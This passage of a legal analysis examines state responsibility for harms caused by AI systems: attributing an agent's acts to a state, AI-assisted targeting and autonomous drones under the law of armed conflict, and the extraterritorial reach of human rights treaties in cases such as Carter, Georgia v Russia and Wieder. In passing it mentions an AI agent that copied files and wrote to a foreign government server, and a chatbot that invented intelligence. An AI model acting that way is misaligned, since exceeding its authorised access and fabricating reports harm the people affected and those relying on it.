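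In the port example, the neighbour would rely on territorial integrity, because the agent disabled equipment on the neighbour's soil. If stray aircraft are a fair comparison, the cyber command's good intentions are no defence. Taking over a governmental function, such as policing, is harder by accident, but a state could interfere with one unintentionally, for instance if its agent corrupted a foreign electoral roll.

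By the same reasoning, if a US military agency had run the agent in Case A instead of OpenAI, Australia could easily attribute the agent's conduct to the United States. Australia would still have to show that copying internal files and writing some files to a government server violated its sovereignty, even though the agent did little damage and no US official wanted it on the server.

### Honest mistakes in targeting

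In an armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. It is unclear whether a commander violates this principle by attacking civilians in the honest and reasonable belief that they are fighters.

Some lawyers think a state can violate the ban on attacking civilians even if nobody intended to attack them. The basic treaty rules do not mention intent, whereas the corresponding war crime requires a wilful attack. Others argue that nobody can direct an attack against civilians without meaning to attack them. Pacholska finds modest support for this second view. In 2005 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on the two states' responsibility for violations during their war, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it looked for evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful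 conduct, such as indiscriminate attacks, and found none. The English High Court described the principle in 2017 as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

States often pay victims of mistaken attacks without admitting liability, which some scholars take as evidence that the mistakes are lawful. Pacholska rejects this inference because states also make such payments after obvious violations.

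Pacholska tests the rule on an imagined military base with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base with machetes for protection and do not respond to warnings. The system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. If no other check was feasible, the killing is arguably lawful. In the other version, the system fires without any separate check. Pacholska concludes that the army has broken the law because it did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The use of AI does not change the legal standard, and human sentries could have caused the same mistake.

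Case B looks more like a breach. The officer gave the target only a brief look, and even on the lenient view a mistake has to be reasonable. The army also has a separate duty to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify targets. If the officer had time to compare the system's recommendation with other surveillance and didn't, the army probably breached that duty. The system's speed should not excuse this, because the army chose to process targets that quickly. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation without properly assessing it, is well documented, so the army should have trained its officers to resist it.

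The affected state could lose on different facts. If the supposed military post had appeared to be minutes from launching a missile, and the officer had made every check that time allowed, the mistake might have been reasonable and the strike lawful, even though it killed civilians.

If Case B is a breach, states other than the affected one can also object. Zigane (2026) explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence* that states owe the fundamental rules of the law of armed conflict to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke the responsibility of the army's home state and respond with lawful measures such as suspending weapons exports. In practice, Zigane writes, alliances and trade make governments reluctant to do so.

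### The drones in Ukraine and the Chinese ship

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two attacks by autonomous drones. In the first, a test near Bakhmut in 2024, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets and that, within the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". If Ukraine's forces launched the swarm, the attack was Ukraine's act. Killing enemy soldiers is not in itself a breach, but launching such a swarm would be very hard to justify if civilians might have been in the area.

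The second attack killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Russian operators had programmed an AI-guided drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and the drone flew without a link to the operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

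That is a serious problem for anyone trying to prosecute an operator, but much less of one for a claim against Russia. If the station was an ordinary civilian one, the attack was unlawful from the start, whatever route the drone took. If it was a military target, the claim would depend on the expected harm to civilians and on whether Russia had good reason to trust an experimental drone to fly over buildings without supervision. Proof may be the greater obstacle because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, it can be impossible to verify what a drone detected or targeted once it has lost contact with its operators.

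US forces prepared to intercept the Chinese ship because of intelligence a chatbot had invented, but they never did. Preparing an operation is not normally a breach, so China would have little to claim for. Boarding the ship could have been a breach, because a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only on limited grounds, such as reasonable suspicion of piracy. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for its losses. The law of the sea therefore makes a state pay for this kind of honest mistake, while the law of targeting may leave the victims to bear their own losses.

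### Proving whose system acted

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose sorting the evidence about autonomous cyber operations into three levels. A finding at one level does not establish a finding at another.

| Level | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Whose system acted? | Several independent forensic markers, such as code, infrastructure and timing |
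| Operational | Who deployed it? | A record identifying the unit or commander who configured and activated it |
| Command | Who commanded the deployment? | Proof that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful use |

The technical definition refers to a system under a state's "effective control", a further use of the phrase that concerns control of a machine rather than of a group, a territory or a person.

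Malik and colleagues apply the levels to past operations. For NotPetya, they treat the technical question as resolved, because a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers identified reused code and infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier intrusion. No public record shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. For Stuxnet, the technical evidence is strong, but there is no public record of authorisation. For Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside US infrastructure that the US government attributed to China, the technical evidence is weak because the attackers avoided leaving recognisable traces.

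The three levels are useful for investigators, but a court should not require all of them before holding a state responsible. The command test comes from the Statute of the International Criminal Court, which deals with the guilt of individuals. For state responsibility under Article 4, it is enough to show that a state organ deployed the system, even if nobody can name the commander. Operational evidence helps to show deployment, since tracing an attack to government computers is usually not enough by itself. Someone else might have taken over the computers.

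The deploying state usually holds the best evidence. Malik and colleagues therefore propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous offensive cyber systems. They examined six such bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive that notification today. The proposal is meant to serve democratic oversight. It would not give a foreign victim access to the file, but it could ensure that someone outside the military had examined the authorisation.

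### What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapons. In 2022 its group of governmental experts affirmed that every internationally wrongful act of a state involving autonomous weapons entails that state's responsibility. The December 2025 version of the group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), goes further. It provides that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It would also require states to investigate incidents that may involve violations. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition of that name, welcomed the continued inclusion of the wording on machines.

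This wording is awkward for any government that wants to use Lee's argument. But the consensus on the December draft was provisional, and the draft contains no new rule of attribution. The draft's ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit could matter more in practice, because a claimant could focus on the decision to use an unpredictable weapon. In August the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of armed conflict, supported that ban, along with requirements that the weapons be predictable and traceable.

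In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged the experts' final report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticised the report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

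The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and to a rule requiring consensus among the 128 parties. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

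Even a binding instrument might not cover Case B. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably qualify, because the draft includes systems whose operators set the target parameters in advance. The targeting system in Case B would not, because it only proposes targets and an officer approves each strike.

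## Human rights duties abroad: control over territory and people

Even if the strike in Case B broke the law of armed conflict, the victims' families still have to establish human rights jurisdiction. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, this requirement comes from Article 1, which obliges member states to secure the Convention's rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction".

Courts usually decide whether a human rights treaty applies abroad by asking whether the state controls the place or the victim. This differs from the test in *Nicaragua*, which uses the state's control over the wrongdoers to decide whether their conduct counts as the state's own. Besson, in *Extraterritoriality in international human rights law*, describes jurisdiction under human rights treaties as a relationship between a particular state and a particular person. All states have human rights duties and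 all people have human rights, but a state does not owe its duties to everyone in the world.

The European Court of Human Rights recognises two main forms of the relationship abroad:

- **Control over territory** depends mainly on the strength of the state's military presence, although its support for a local administration also counts. The state must secure the full range of Convention rights to everyone in the area.
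- **Control over persons**, which the Court calls "State agent authority and control", is clearest when soldiers or police hold a prisoner. The state owes that person only the rights relevant to the situation. An army that detains a man abroad must not torture him, but it does not have to educate his children.

### Passing one test and failing the other

On 12 August 2008, during the five-day war between Russia and Georgia, a missile carrying cluster munitions hit the main square of the Georgian town of Gori. It killed the Dutch cameraman Stan Storimans and seriously injured two colleagues. Dutch investigators identified it as an Iskander, a missile that only Russia had. If they were right, the attack was attributable to Russia under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles. But in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that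 the victims had not been within Russia's jurisdiction when the missile struck, so it could not rule on whether Russia had violated their right to life.

The case of the shopkeeper in the occupied town is the reverse, because the occupying state had jurisdiction but the militia's killing was not the state's act.

Courts have sometimes blurred the tests for jurisdiction and attribution, partly because the same evidence can be relevant to both. Money, weapons and political backing for a local administration can show that a state controls the territory, and also that the administration depends on the state so completely that its acts are the state's own. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had controlled the separatist areas of eastern Ukraine since May 2014, and that the separatists' acts there were attributable to Russia. It did not make clear which rule of attribution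 it was using, and the Human Rights Law Centre, an intervener in the case, asked it to clarify. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Court explained that the separatists had been completely dependent on Russia and were in effect its organs. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, points out that the Court dealt with attribution and jurisdiction separately and found both.

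Control over persons is harder to separate from attribution because the people with power over the victim must be the state's agents. A court must therefore decide whom they worked for as part of the jurisdiction test.

### From Belgrade to Basra

In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the headquarters of Radio-Television Serbia in Belgrade, killing 16 people. A survivor and relatives of the dead brought a case against 17 European members of the alliance. In *Banković* (2001) the European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible because jurisdiction was primarily territorial and NATO did not control Belgrade. The applicants argued that dropping a bomb on people brought them within the attacking state's jurisdiction. The Court replied that Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights would then cover anyone a state party harmed anywhere in the world, and that asking whether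 the Convention applied would be the same as asking whether someone was a victim of a violation.

The Court also relied on the fact that Yugoslavia was not a party to the Convention. *Al-Skeini* (2011) greatly weakened that argument. The case concerned Iraqi civilians killed by British soldiers in and around Basra in 2003, several of them shot during patrols and raids. Iraq was not a party either, but the Court held that the dead had been within British jurisdiction. Britain was an occupying power and had taken on some powers of government, including responsibility for security in south-east Iraq. A soldier who shot someone during a security operation was therefore exercising British authority over that person.

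*Jaloud* (2014) extended this to a state that was not an occupying power. Azhar Sabah Jaloud died after the car he was travelling in came under fire at a checkpoint in south-eastern Iraq. The court found that he was within Dutch jurisdiction because the checkpoint was set up to assert authority over the people passing through it, and a Dutch officer commanded and directly supervised those running it.

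Neither judgment required full control over the territory, but Britain and the Netherlands had both accepted responsibility for security in the area before anyone fired a shot. The army in Case B has not accepted any such responsibility.

In other cases the Court found jurisdiction because the violence took place at close quarters. Turkish and Turkish Cypriot forces beat one man to death in the United Nations buffer zone in Cyprus and fired into a crowd there from close range. Just Security's *Georgia v Russia* adds a case in which Turkish helicopters killed people near the Iranian border. That case is a weak precedent for victims of air strikes because Turkey did not dispute jurisdiction and the victims may have been on Turkish soil.

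### Georgia v Russia (II) and the "context of chaos"

The 2008 war between Georgia and Russia led to the Court's first case since *Banković* about bombing and shelling in a war between states. Georgia complained of more than 75 Russian air attacks in five days. In January 2021 the Court held, by eleven votes to six, that the victims of the active fighting had not been within Russia's jurisdiction (press release, *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict*, 2021). It also held, by sixteen votes to one, that Russia did have jurisdiction over events after the ceasefire.

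In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned mainly that when two armies are fighting for an area "in a context of chaos", neither controls it. The Court held that the chaos also ruled out control over individuals. It distinguished the shootings and beatings in earlier cases as "isolated and specific acts involving an element of proximity".

The first step makes sense, because an army does not control a street it is still fighting to capture. The second is much less convincing, because a gunner may have complete power over whether a family lives or dies without controlling the street outside their house. The judgment itself quotes a European Union fact-finding report, according to which most analysts considered Russia's operations "well-planned and well-executed".

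The Court also had practical concerns about the many victims and disputed incidents, the enormous amount of evidence, and the separate body of law written for war. In its view, states would have to give it a clearer legal basis if they wanted it to judge active combat. These worries are understandable for an overloaded court, but they have little to do with whether Russia had power over the people it bombed.

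### Investigating a death abroad: Hanan v Germany

Less than four weeks later, the Court decided a case that looks quite like Case B. In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had stolen near Kunduz, believing that only insurgents were around them. The bombs killed dozens of people, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan.

Hanan complained only about Germany's investigation. The Court held that Germany had jurisdiction over this complaint because of "special features" of the case. Germany had kept the exclusive right to prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes, so Afghanistan could not prosecute them, and German and international law already required Germany to investigate. The Court then found the investigation adequate and rejected the complaint.

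The duty to investigate can therefore exist even if the killing itself falls outside the Convention. The Court found that Russia had failed to investigate Storimans' death properly, and awarded €10,000 jointly to his wife and children and €10,000 to each injured colleague. It rejected their claim for lost earnings and medical costs because the failure to investigate had not caused those losses.

For the families in Case B, an investigation could be valuable in its own right, because it might reveal what the system showed the officer and how long the officer looked at it. But they could not count on getting one, because the special features in *Hanan* came from a particular military deployment, and they would have to show something comparable about the army's home state.

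### Carter v Russia: power over one man's life

In 2006 Andrei Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector, in London. They put polonium-210, a rare radioactive substance, in a teapot from which he poured a drink. Russia did not control London and had not detained Litvinenko.

In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Litvinenko's killing amounted to "physical power and control over his life in a situation of proximate targeting". The two men had planned the murder, made three attempts and knew that the poison would kill. Litvinenko was their intended target rather than someone harmed incidentally, and he could do nothing to escape. As Doughty Street Chambers notes in *The long reach of the ECHR*, his widow did not have to show that Russian agents had arrested or detained him.

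The Court then considered whether the killing was attributable to Russia. It reasoned that the polonium must have come from a reactor under state control and that neither man had a personal reason to kill Litvinenko. A rogue operation was theoretically possible, but only Russia had the information to prove it, so the burden of proof shifted to Russia. Russia refused to hand over its investigation file, and the Court held it responsible.

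That approach to evidence could help in AI cases, where the state is likely to have the logs. The reach of "proximate targeting" is less clear. It might require the killers to be physically near the victim, as Lugovoy and Kovtun were when they administered the poison, or it might mean that they singled him out and acted directly on his body. The word "proximate" suggests the first reading, but much of the Court's reasoning concerned planning, knowledge and escape, which do not depend on distance.

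### What the 2025 judgment changed

*Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* covered events from 2014 to September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. Jurisdiction was straightforward in occupied areas but harder to establish over people whom Russia shelled and bombed in places it did not control.

This time the Court held that the people under attack were within Russia's jurisdiction. It found that Russia's attacks were extensive, strategically planned and intended to take territory from Ukraine, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". By attacking in this way, the Court reasoned, Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected. The Court relied on *Al-Skeini* and *Jaloud*, but the comparison is strained because Britain had undertaken to keep order in Basra, whereas Russia had undertaken nothing for the people it was shelling.

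Jurisdiction was easier to establish in the case of flight MH17. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the Malaysia Airlines jet over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, including 196 Dutch nationals (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025). The missile was fired from separatist territory under Russian control, and the aircraft was above that territory. The Court found that Russia had violated the passengers' right to life. According to its *Q&A* (2025) on the judgment, whoever fired the missile had done nothing to verify the target. The claimants did not need to prove who that was. A similar mistake by an AI system in territory under an army's control would raise no special problem of jurisdiction.

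The Court did not overrule its 2021 judgment in the Ukraine case, so some commentators go too far in concluding that human rights law now covers the battlefield generally. Khachatryan wrote that the Ukraine judgment closed the loophole of 2021, and the title of JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) conveys the same idea. But in October 2025, three months after the Ukraine judgment, the Court applied the 2021 exclusion to the death of Storimans. His family and the Dutch government argued that there had been no chaos either where the missile was launched or where it landed. Witnesses had seen no military forces on the square, and Dutch investigators had concluded that the Georgian army had already left Gori. The Court replied that the Ukraine judgment rested on the evidence about a different war.

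The distinction between the two wars is weak. Russia also planned its operations in Georgia well, if most analysts were right, and the Court itself said in 2021 that Russian forces were trying to establish control over parts of Georgia. The war in Ukraine was far longer and more destructive, and Russia's aims were more extreme. Those differences matter morally, but they do not explain why Russia had power over people under its missiles in Kharkiv but not in Gori.

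The Court's reasoning changed more clearly on the laws of war. In 2021 the Court cited the existence of those laws as one reason for declining jurisdiction. In 2025 it interpreted them alongside the Convention and found that Russia had broken both. Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, sees this as a move away from the Court's traditional caution. Once a claimant has established jurisdiction, the Court is now much more willing to examine how an army chose its target.

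### Is the power to kill power enough?

The Human Rights Law Centre proposed to the Court that a state exercises authority and control over anyone its agents kill, regardless of the means or distance. Without this rule, a state would answer for poisoning one man but not for killing thousands with artillery.

Those who favour limits argue from the word "secure" that a state can secure only the rights it has the power to protect, and a pilot flying over a foreign city cannot provide courts or policing to the people below. This is a good argument against making the state responsible for every Convention right in the city, but a much weaker one against making it responsible for the right to life. The pilot can respect that right by not dropping an unlawful bomb, and the Court has accepted since *Al-Skeini* that a state may owe a person some Convention rights without owing all of them.

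The British government, which supported holding Russia responsible for most of the violations on narrower grounds, had other objections. It argued that jurisdiction should be a clear threshold, because if it depended on whether an attack was unlawful, the Court would have to decide the merits before deciding whether it could hear the case. Britain also worried about the effect on legitimate operations, such as NATO's defence of a member state, and pointed out that the laws of war already apply and that the International Criminal Court can prosecute violations.

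The Centre's rule largely avoids the first problem, because it depends only on whether a state's agent killed the person. The court considers whether the killing was lawful at a later stage. An ally that follows the laws of war would have to defend its strikes in court, which is a real burden, but it would not automatically lose. Poland replied to the last point that the laws of war give victims no complaints procedure comparable to the Convention's.

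The Convention's text also supports the wider view. Article 15 lets a state suspend some of its obligations in an emergency, and makes an exception to the right to life for deaths from "lawful acts of war". The exception would have little purpose if the Convention did not apply to acts of war. Britain answered that states do not use Article 15 when they fight abroad, which suggests they think the Convention does not apply. But states may have other reasons for not using it, and Poland suggested that some might forget to.

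Tzevelekos (2014), in *Reconstructing the Effective Control Criterion in Extraterritorial Human Rights Breaches*, goes further than the Centre. He argues that when a state itself causes the harm, effective control should matter only for attribution and should not be a condition of jurisdiction. In his view, the Court invented the condition to keep its work within Europe. Dropping the condition would remove the anomaly in the Storimans case, but it would also cover every kind of harm a state does abroad, including minor ones, so a rule limited to killing is easier to defend.

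The number of cases would be a serious problem under either proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond the Fog of War* (2025) reports that about 9,500 individual applications connected with the war in Ukraine were pending when the Court gave judgment. A shortage of judges justifies hiring more or grouping similar claims, but it should not determine whether a state had power over the people it killed.

The Centre's rule is not currently the law. Five Nordic governments told the Court that, as far as they knew, it had never treated the use of force abroad as enough by itself. The Storimans judgment is consistent with their statement.

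### Four versions of the air strike

If the army in Case B belongs to a state that is party to the European Convention, the families' chances of success depend heavily on details that would have meant little to the people in the house.

If the house is in territory the army occupies, the families can easily establish jurisdiction, because the army's home state controls the area. That state owed everyone in the house the full range of Convention rights. The families can then argue directly about whether the officer did enough to verify the target, including what role the AI system played.

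**The house is in a war zone.** If the army is carrying out a long, planned campaign to take over the country, the families can rely on the 2025 judgment. In a short war over contested ground, they will probably lose under the 2021 judgment. They could argue that an army that selects its targets with software and records each step is hardly acting in chaos. The records might resolve the Court's concern about establishing the facts, but the Storimans case suggests that proof of a deliberate strike with a sophisticated weapon is not enough. Victims of a single careless strike by an army with no wish to conquer anything would also have a weaker claim to jurisdiction than victims of a war of conquest, even if the harm is the same.

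The best case for extending *Carter* is one in which the army kills a named person whom an AI system has followed for weeks. The system combines drone video, phone signals and face recognition to find the man each time he leaves a building, and an officer orders the strike once he is alone. Like Litvinenko, he is the target of a planned operation by people who know their weapon will kill him. The state will reply that its drone operator was hundreds of kilometres away and that *Carter* did not involve a military operation.

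Weeks of tracking do not clearly amount to power over him under the existing cases. He can still go to work and visit friends, and may not know that anyone is watching. Papachristodoulou (2024), in *The Exercise of State Power over Migrants at Sea*, argues that control does not require physical contact. European states use drones to locate migrant boats and pass the positions to other countries, whose authorities can then intercept the boats. The state operating the drone can largely determine what happens to the people on board, even if it never touches the boat.

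Besson warns against treating a state's mere capacity to act as a duty to act. If the ability to find and strike someone were enough, a state with good satellites and long-range missiles might owe human rights duties to most of the world. A better test would require that the state has singled the man out, can act against him at once, and is using that ability. An armed drone that follows him under orders to kill meets all three conditions. He is arguably in a worse position than Litvinenko, who survived two attempts before the third succeeded. Weeks of tracking are strong evidence that the state has singled him out, but this test would not require a minimum number of days.

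This version is harder to apply when the system makes a mistake. If it confused a teacher with a militia commander and followed the teacher for weeks, the teacher should still count as the target, because the army tracked and struck him. A neighbour killed in the same explosion has a weaker case, since the Court stressed in *Carter* that Litvinenko was not an accidental victim.

If software picks the person seconds before the strike, the families would probably fail. The Court has repeatedly said that an "instantaneous extraterritorial act" does not create jurisdiction, and the army had no connection with this person until the software produced a target. The families could point out that the forces who fired into the crowd in Cyprus had not studied their victims for weeks either, but those forces were closer to the crowd than a missile operator is to a target.

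This result is hard to justify. The person had no more chance of escape than someone the army had watched for a month, and the army took less care to find out who the person was. If courts base jurisdiction on long surveillance, an army could reduce its exposure to human rights claims by giving its officers less time to check identities.

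## Human rights duties abroad: control over the source of the harm

Some human rights bodies accept that a state can owe duties to people abroad when it controls the source of the harm, meaning the activity that injures them, even if it has no power over the place or the person. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the company, its computers and its regulator may all be in one country while the victim is in another.

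### Reading foreigners' data

European law is clearest when the harm is a loss of privacy. Joshua Wieder in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin both suspected that British intelligence agencies had collected their communications through bulk surveillance. In 2016 a British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because it held that Britain had no duty under the European Convention to respect the privacy of people outside the country.

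In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It held that the interference happens where officials intercept, search, examine and use the communications, wherever the sender is. The Court compared this to a house search. A police search of a London home falls within British jurisdiction even if the owner is in Spain. Because the agencies had acted in Britain, the Court did not need to ask whether Britain controlled the applicants, who were in Florida and Berlin. It found a violation because the surveillance regime lacked safeguards such as independent authorisation.

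Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already reached a similar result on different grounds in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020). Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals, most of them journalists, challenged a law that let Germany's foreign intelligence service search the communications of foreigners abroad. Parliament had assumed that these people had no rights under the German constitution. The court held that the constitution binds German authorities wherever they act, even if they control neither the territory nor the person affected. It found that this does not interfere in other countries' affairs, because the rule restricts only Germany's own agencies. According to the court's press release, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), the constitution applies whether the service conducts the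 surveillance from Germany or from abroad.

Together the rulings settle much of the question of jurisdiction over AI systems that analyse foreigners' data. Suppose a British agency intercepts a million emails and uses a language model on its own servers to pick out the writers who seem hostile to Britain. Those writers are within British jurisdiction wherever they live. Replacing a human analyst with a model does not change this, because the agency is still examining and using the emails in Britain.

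The Federal Constitutional Court also said that parliament may have to regulate the service's use of algorithms, in particular so that an independent body can review it. Parliament must also set rules for intrusive methods such as complex cross-checking of data. Before the service passes personal data to a foreign agency, it must make sure that the agency will not use the data for political persecution or to torture or kill people unlawfully. This condition could matter if the foreign agency feeds the data into a targeting system.

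Foreigners who have rights may still get less protection than citizens. The German court allowed bulk surveillance of foreigners abroad, subject to safeguards, but ruled out bulk surveillance that singles out German citizens, because German authorities can more easily take further action against Germans. Both rulings also concern only what states do, so they do not cover a company that collects foreigners' messages to train a model.

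### Acting on computers abroad

The reasoning in *Wieder* is harder to apply to an AI agent that enters a foreign computer. Suppose a British agency runs an agent on a server in England, and the agent breaks into a laptop in Florida. If the agent copies the files and the agency examines them in England, the examination takes place in Britain. If the agent only deletes the files, only the sending of commands takes place in Britain. The comparison with a house search no longer helps, because the laptop, which corresponds to the house, is in Florida.

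The European Court of Human Rights has had one good opportunity to address this, when Privacy International and others complained about British hacking of devices abroad. The Court dismissed the case in 2020 because the applicants had not first used all the remedies available in Britain.

Physical injury is harder still. In *Wieder* the Court distinguished communications from parts of private life, such as physical integrity, that cannot easily be separated from the person's body. If the agent shuts down the ventilators in a foreign hospital, the injury happens where the patients are. They would have to rely on *Carter*, the Litvinenko case, and would probably fail unless the agency had singled them out. A European state might therefore have to answer for reading a patient's emails but not for switching off the patient's ventilator. This is very hard to justify, since the second is more dangerous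 to the patient.

The German approach fits these examples better. The court reasoned that fundamental rights should protect people whenever the German state acts, regardless of where or towards whom. That reasoning covers the laptop and seems to cover the ventilator too. But the court's holding concerned only the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press, and only as protections against interference by the state itself. The court added that a duty to protect people from others might work differently abroad. The ruling therefore gives little help to someone harmed by a German company's AI agent.

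### How the wider test developed

Human rights bodies developed the wider test mainly in response to pollution. Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean Sea, on which many coastal and island communities depend. In *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* (2017), the Court said that when environmental damage crosses a border and violates human rights, the victims are within the jurisdiction of the state where the damage originated. The Court required a causal link between what happened on that state's territory and the violation.

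The Court reasoned that the state of origin has effective control over the harmful activity and can prevent the damage. Suppose a factory poisons a river that people in the next country drink from. Of the two governments, only the upstream one can close the factory. This is yet another use of "effective control", because the upstream state controls the factory, not the people who drink the water.

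In its 2025 opinion on the climate emergency, which Chile and Colombia had requested, the Court called for "enhanced" due diligence because the danger is so serious. It also said that states should require companies to identify and deal with the climate effects of their operations and supply chains. A similar duty would suit AI developers, since much of the harm occurs after a customer has built something on their model. But both opinions are advisory and concern the environment, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

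The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies its version to more than environmental harm. In *General Comment 36* (2018), on the right to life, it wrote that a state's jurisdiction includes people abroad whose right to life is affected by the state's "military or other activities" in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. States must also ensure that companies based on their territory respect the right to life when those companies' activities have such an impact abroad.

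This test is far better for the families in Case B than the European one. The officer approved a strike on the house, and the deaths of the people inside were a direct and foreseeable result, even though the officer had misidentified them. The families would not have to show that the army occupied the area or had followed anyone for weeks. The Committee also wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life.

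Two of the Committee's decisions show more clearly how it applies the test. In October 2013 a boat carrying several hundred migrants began to sink in the Mediterranean, outside Italian waters. Passengers phoned the Italian rescue centre, which passed the case to Malta, although an Italian navy ship was close by. More than 200 people died. In a decision published in 2021, the Committee held that the passengers had been within Italy's jurisdiction because the phone calls, the nearby ship and Italy's duties under the law of the sea had together created a special relationship of dependency. The Committee therefore looked for a connection between Italy and these particular passengers, in addition to foreseeable harm.

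In the earlier decision, *Yassin v Canada* (2017), Palestinian villagers complained that two companies registered in Canada were building homes for Israeli settlers on the villagers' land. The Committee accepted that a state may have to ensure that its companies do not impair human rights abroad. But it found the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not sufficiently shown how Canada's own conduct was connected with the violation. Victims of AI companies are likely to have the same difficulty, because a complaint against a company's home state must show what the state failed to do as well as what the company did.

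In *Sacchi v Argentina* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the Inter-American approach to a climate change complaint by sixteen children about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee said that children abroad are within the jurisdiction of the state where emissions originate if that state controls the sources of the emissions and its acts or omissions are causally linked to the harm. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable to the state and significant for the children. The children met these conditions, but the Committee rejected their complaint because they had not first tried the national courts.

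Some treaties do not mention jurisdiction in their general clause on states' duties. The most important is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects the right to health. Freedom of association appears both in this treaty and in the one on civil and political rights. Kanalan, in *Extraterritorial State Obligations Beyond the Concept of Jurisdiction*, points out the odd result that, on the usual reading, this freedom depends on jurisdiction only under the treaty on civil and political rights.

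### Why the European Court refused

In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people complained about the climate policies of Portugal and 32 other European states. They said heatwaves and wildfires were harming their health and disrupting their lives. They lived in Portugal, so only Portugal clearly had jurisdiction over them. They asked the European Court to find that the other states had jurisdiction too, because those states controlled emissions that affected the applicants' rights.

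The Court accepted much of the factual argument. States have ultimate control over the public and private activities that produce emissions on their territory, and there is some causal relationship between those emissions and harm to people elsewhere. But it did not accept that this was enough for jurisdiction, for three main reasons:

- Jurisdiction abroad requires control over the person, and control over the person's interests is not enough. The Court made an exception for intentional killings by state agents, such as Litvinenko's.
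- States could not predict how far their duties extended. Almost anyone in the world could be affected by emissions from Europe, so the new test would expand jurisdiction practically without limit.
- The Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child were working with a different idea of jurisdiction, which the European Court had never recognised.

It also rejected the complaint against Portugal, because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

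How much of this applies to AI depends on the reason. Greenhouse gases from billions of sources mix in the atmosphere, so no one can trace a particular heatwave to a particular country's power stations. AI harm is often much easier to trace. OpenAI has said what its agent did on the Medicare site, and in Case C the chatbot's records would show what it told each patient. A court could accept jurisdiction in such cases without making every state answerable to everyone who suffers in a heatwave.

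But the requirement of control over the person applies however many causes the harm has. A patient injured by a single foreign chatbot is no more under the control of the company's home state than the applicants in Portugal were under Norway's. Unless the Court changes its position, people harmed abroad by a private AI company will probably lose against its home state in Strasbourg.

### Does the test work for AI?

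The argument for applying the wider test to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The state can regulate the company that develops or deploys the AI system.
2. It is foreseeable that the system will harm people abroad if the state does not regulate it properly.
3. People abroad who suffer that harm are therefore within the state's jurisdiction.

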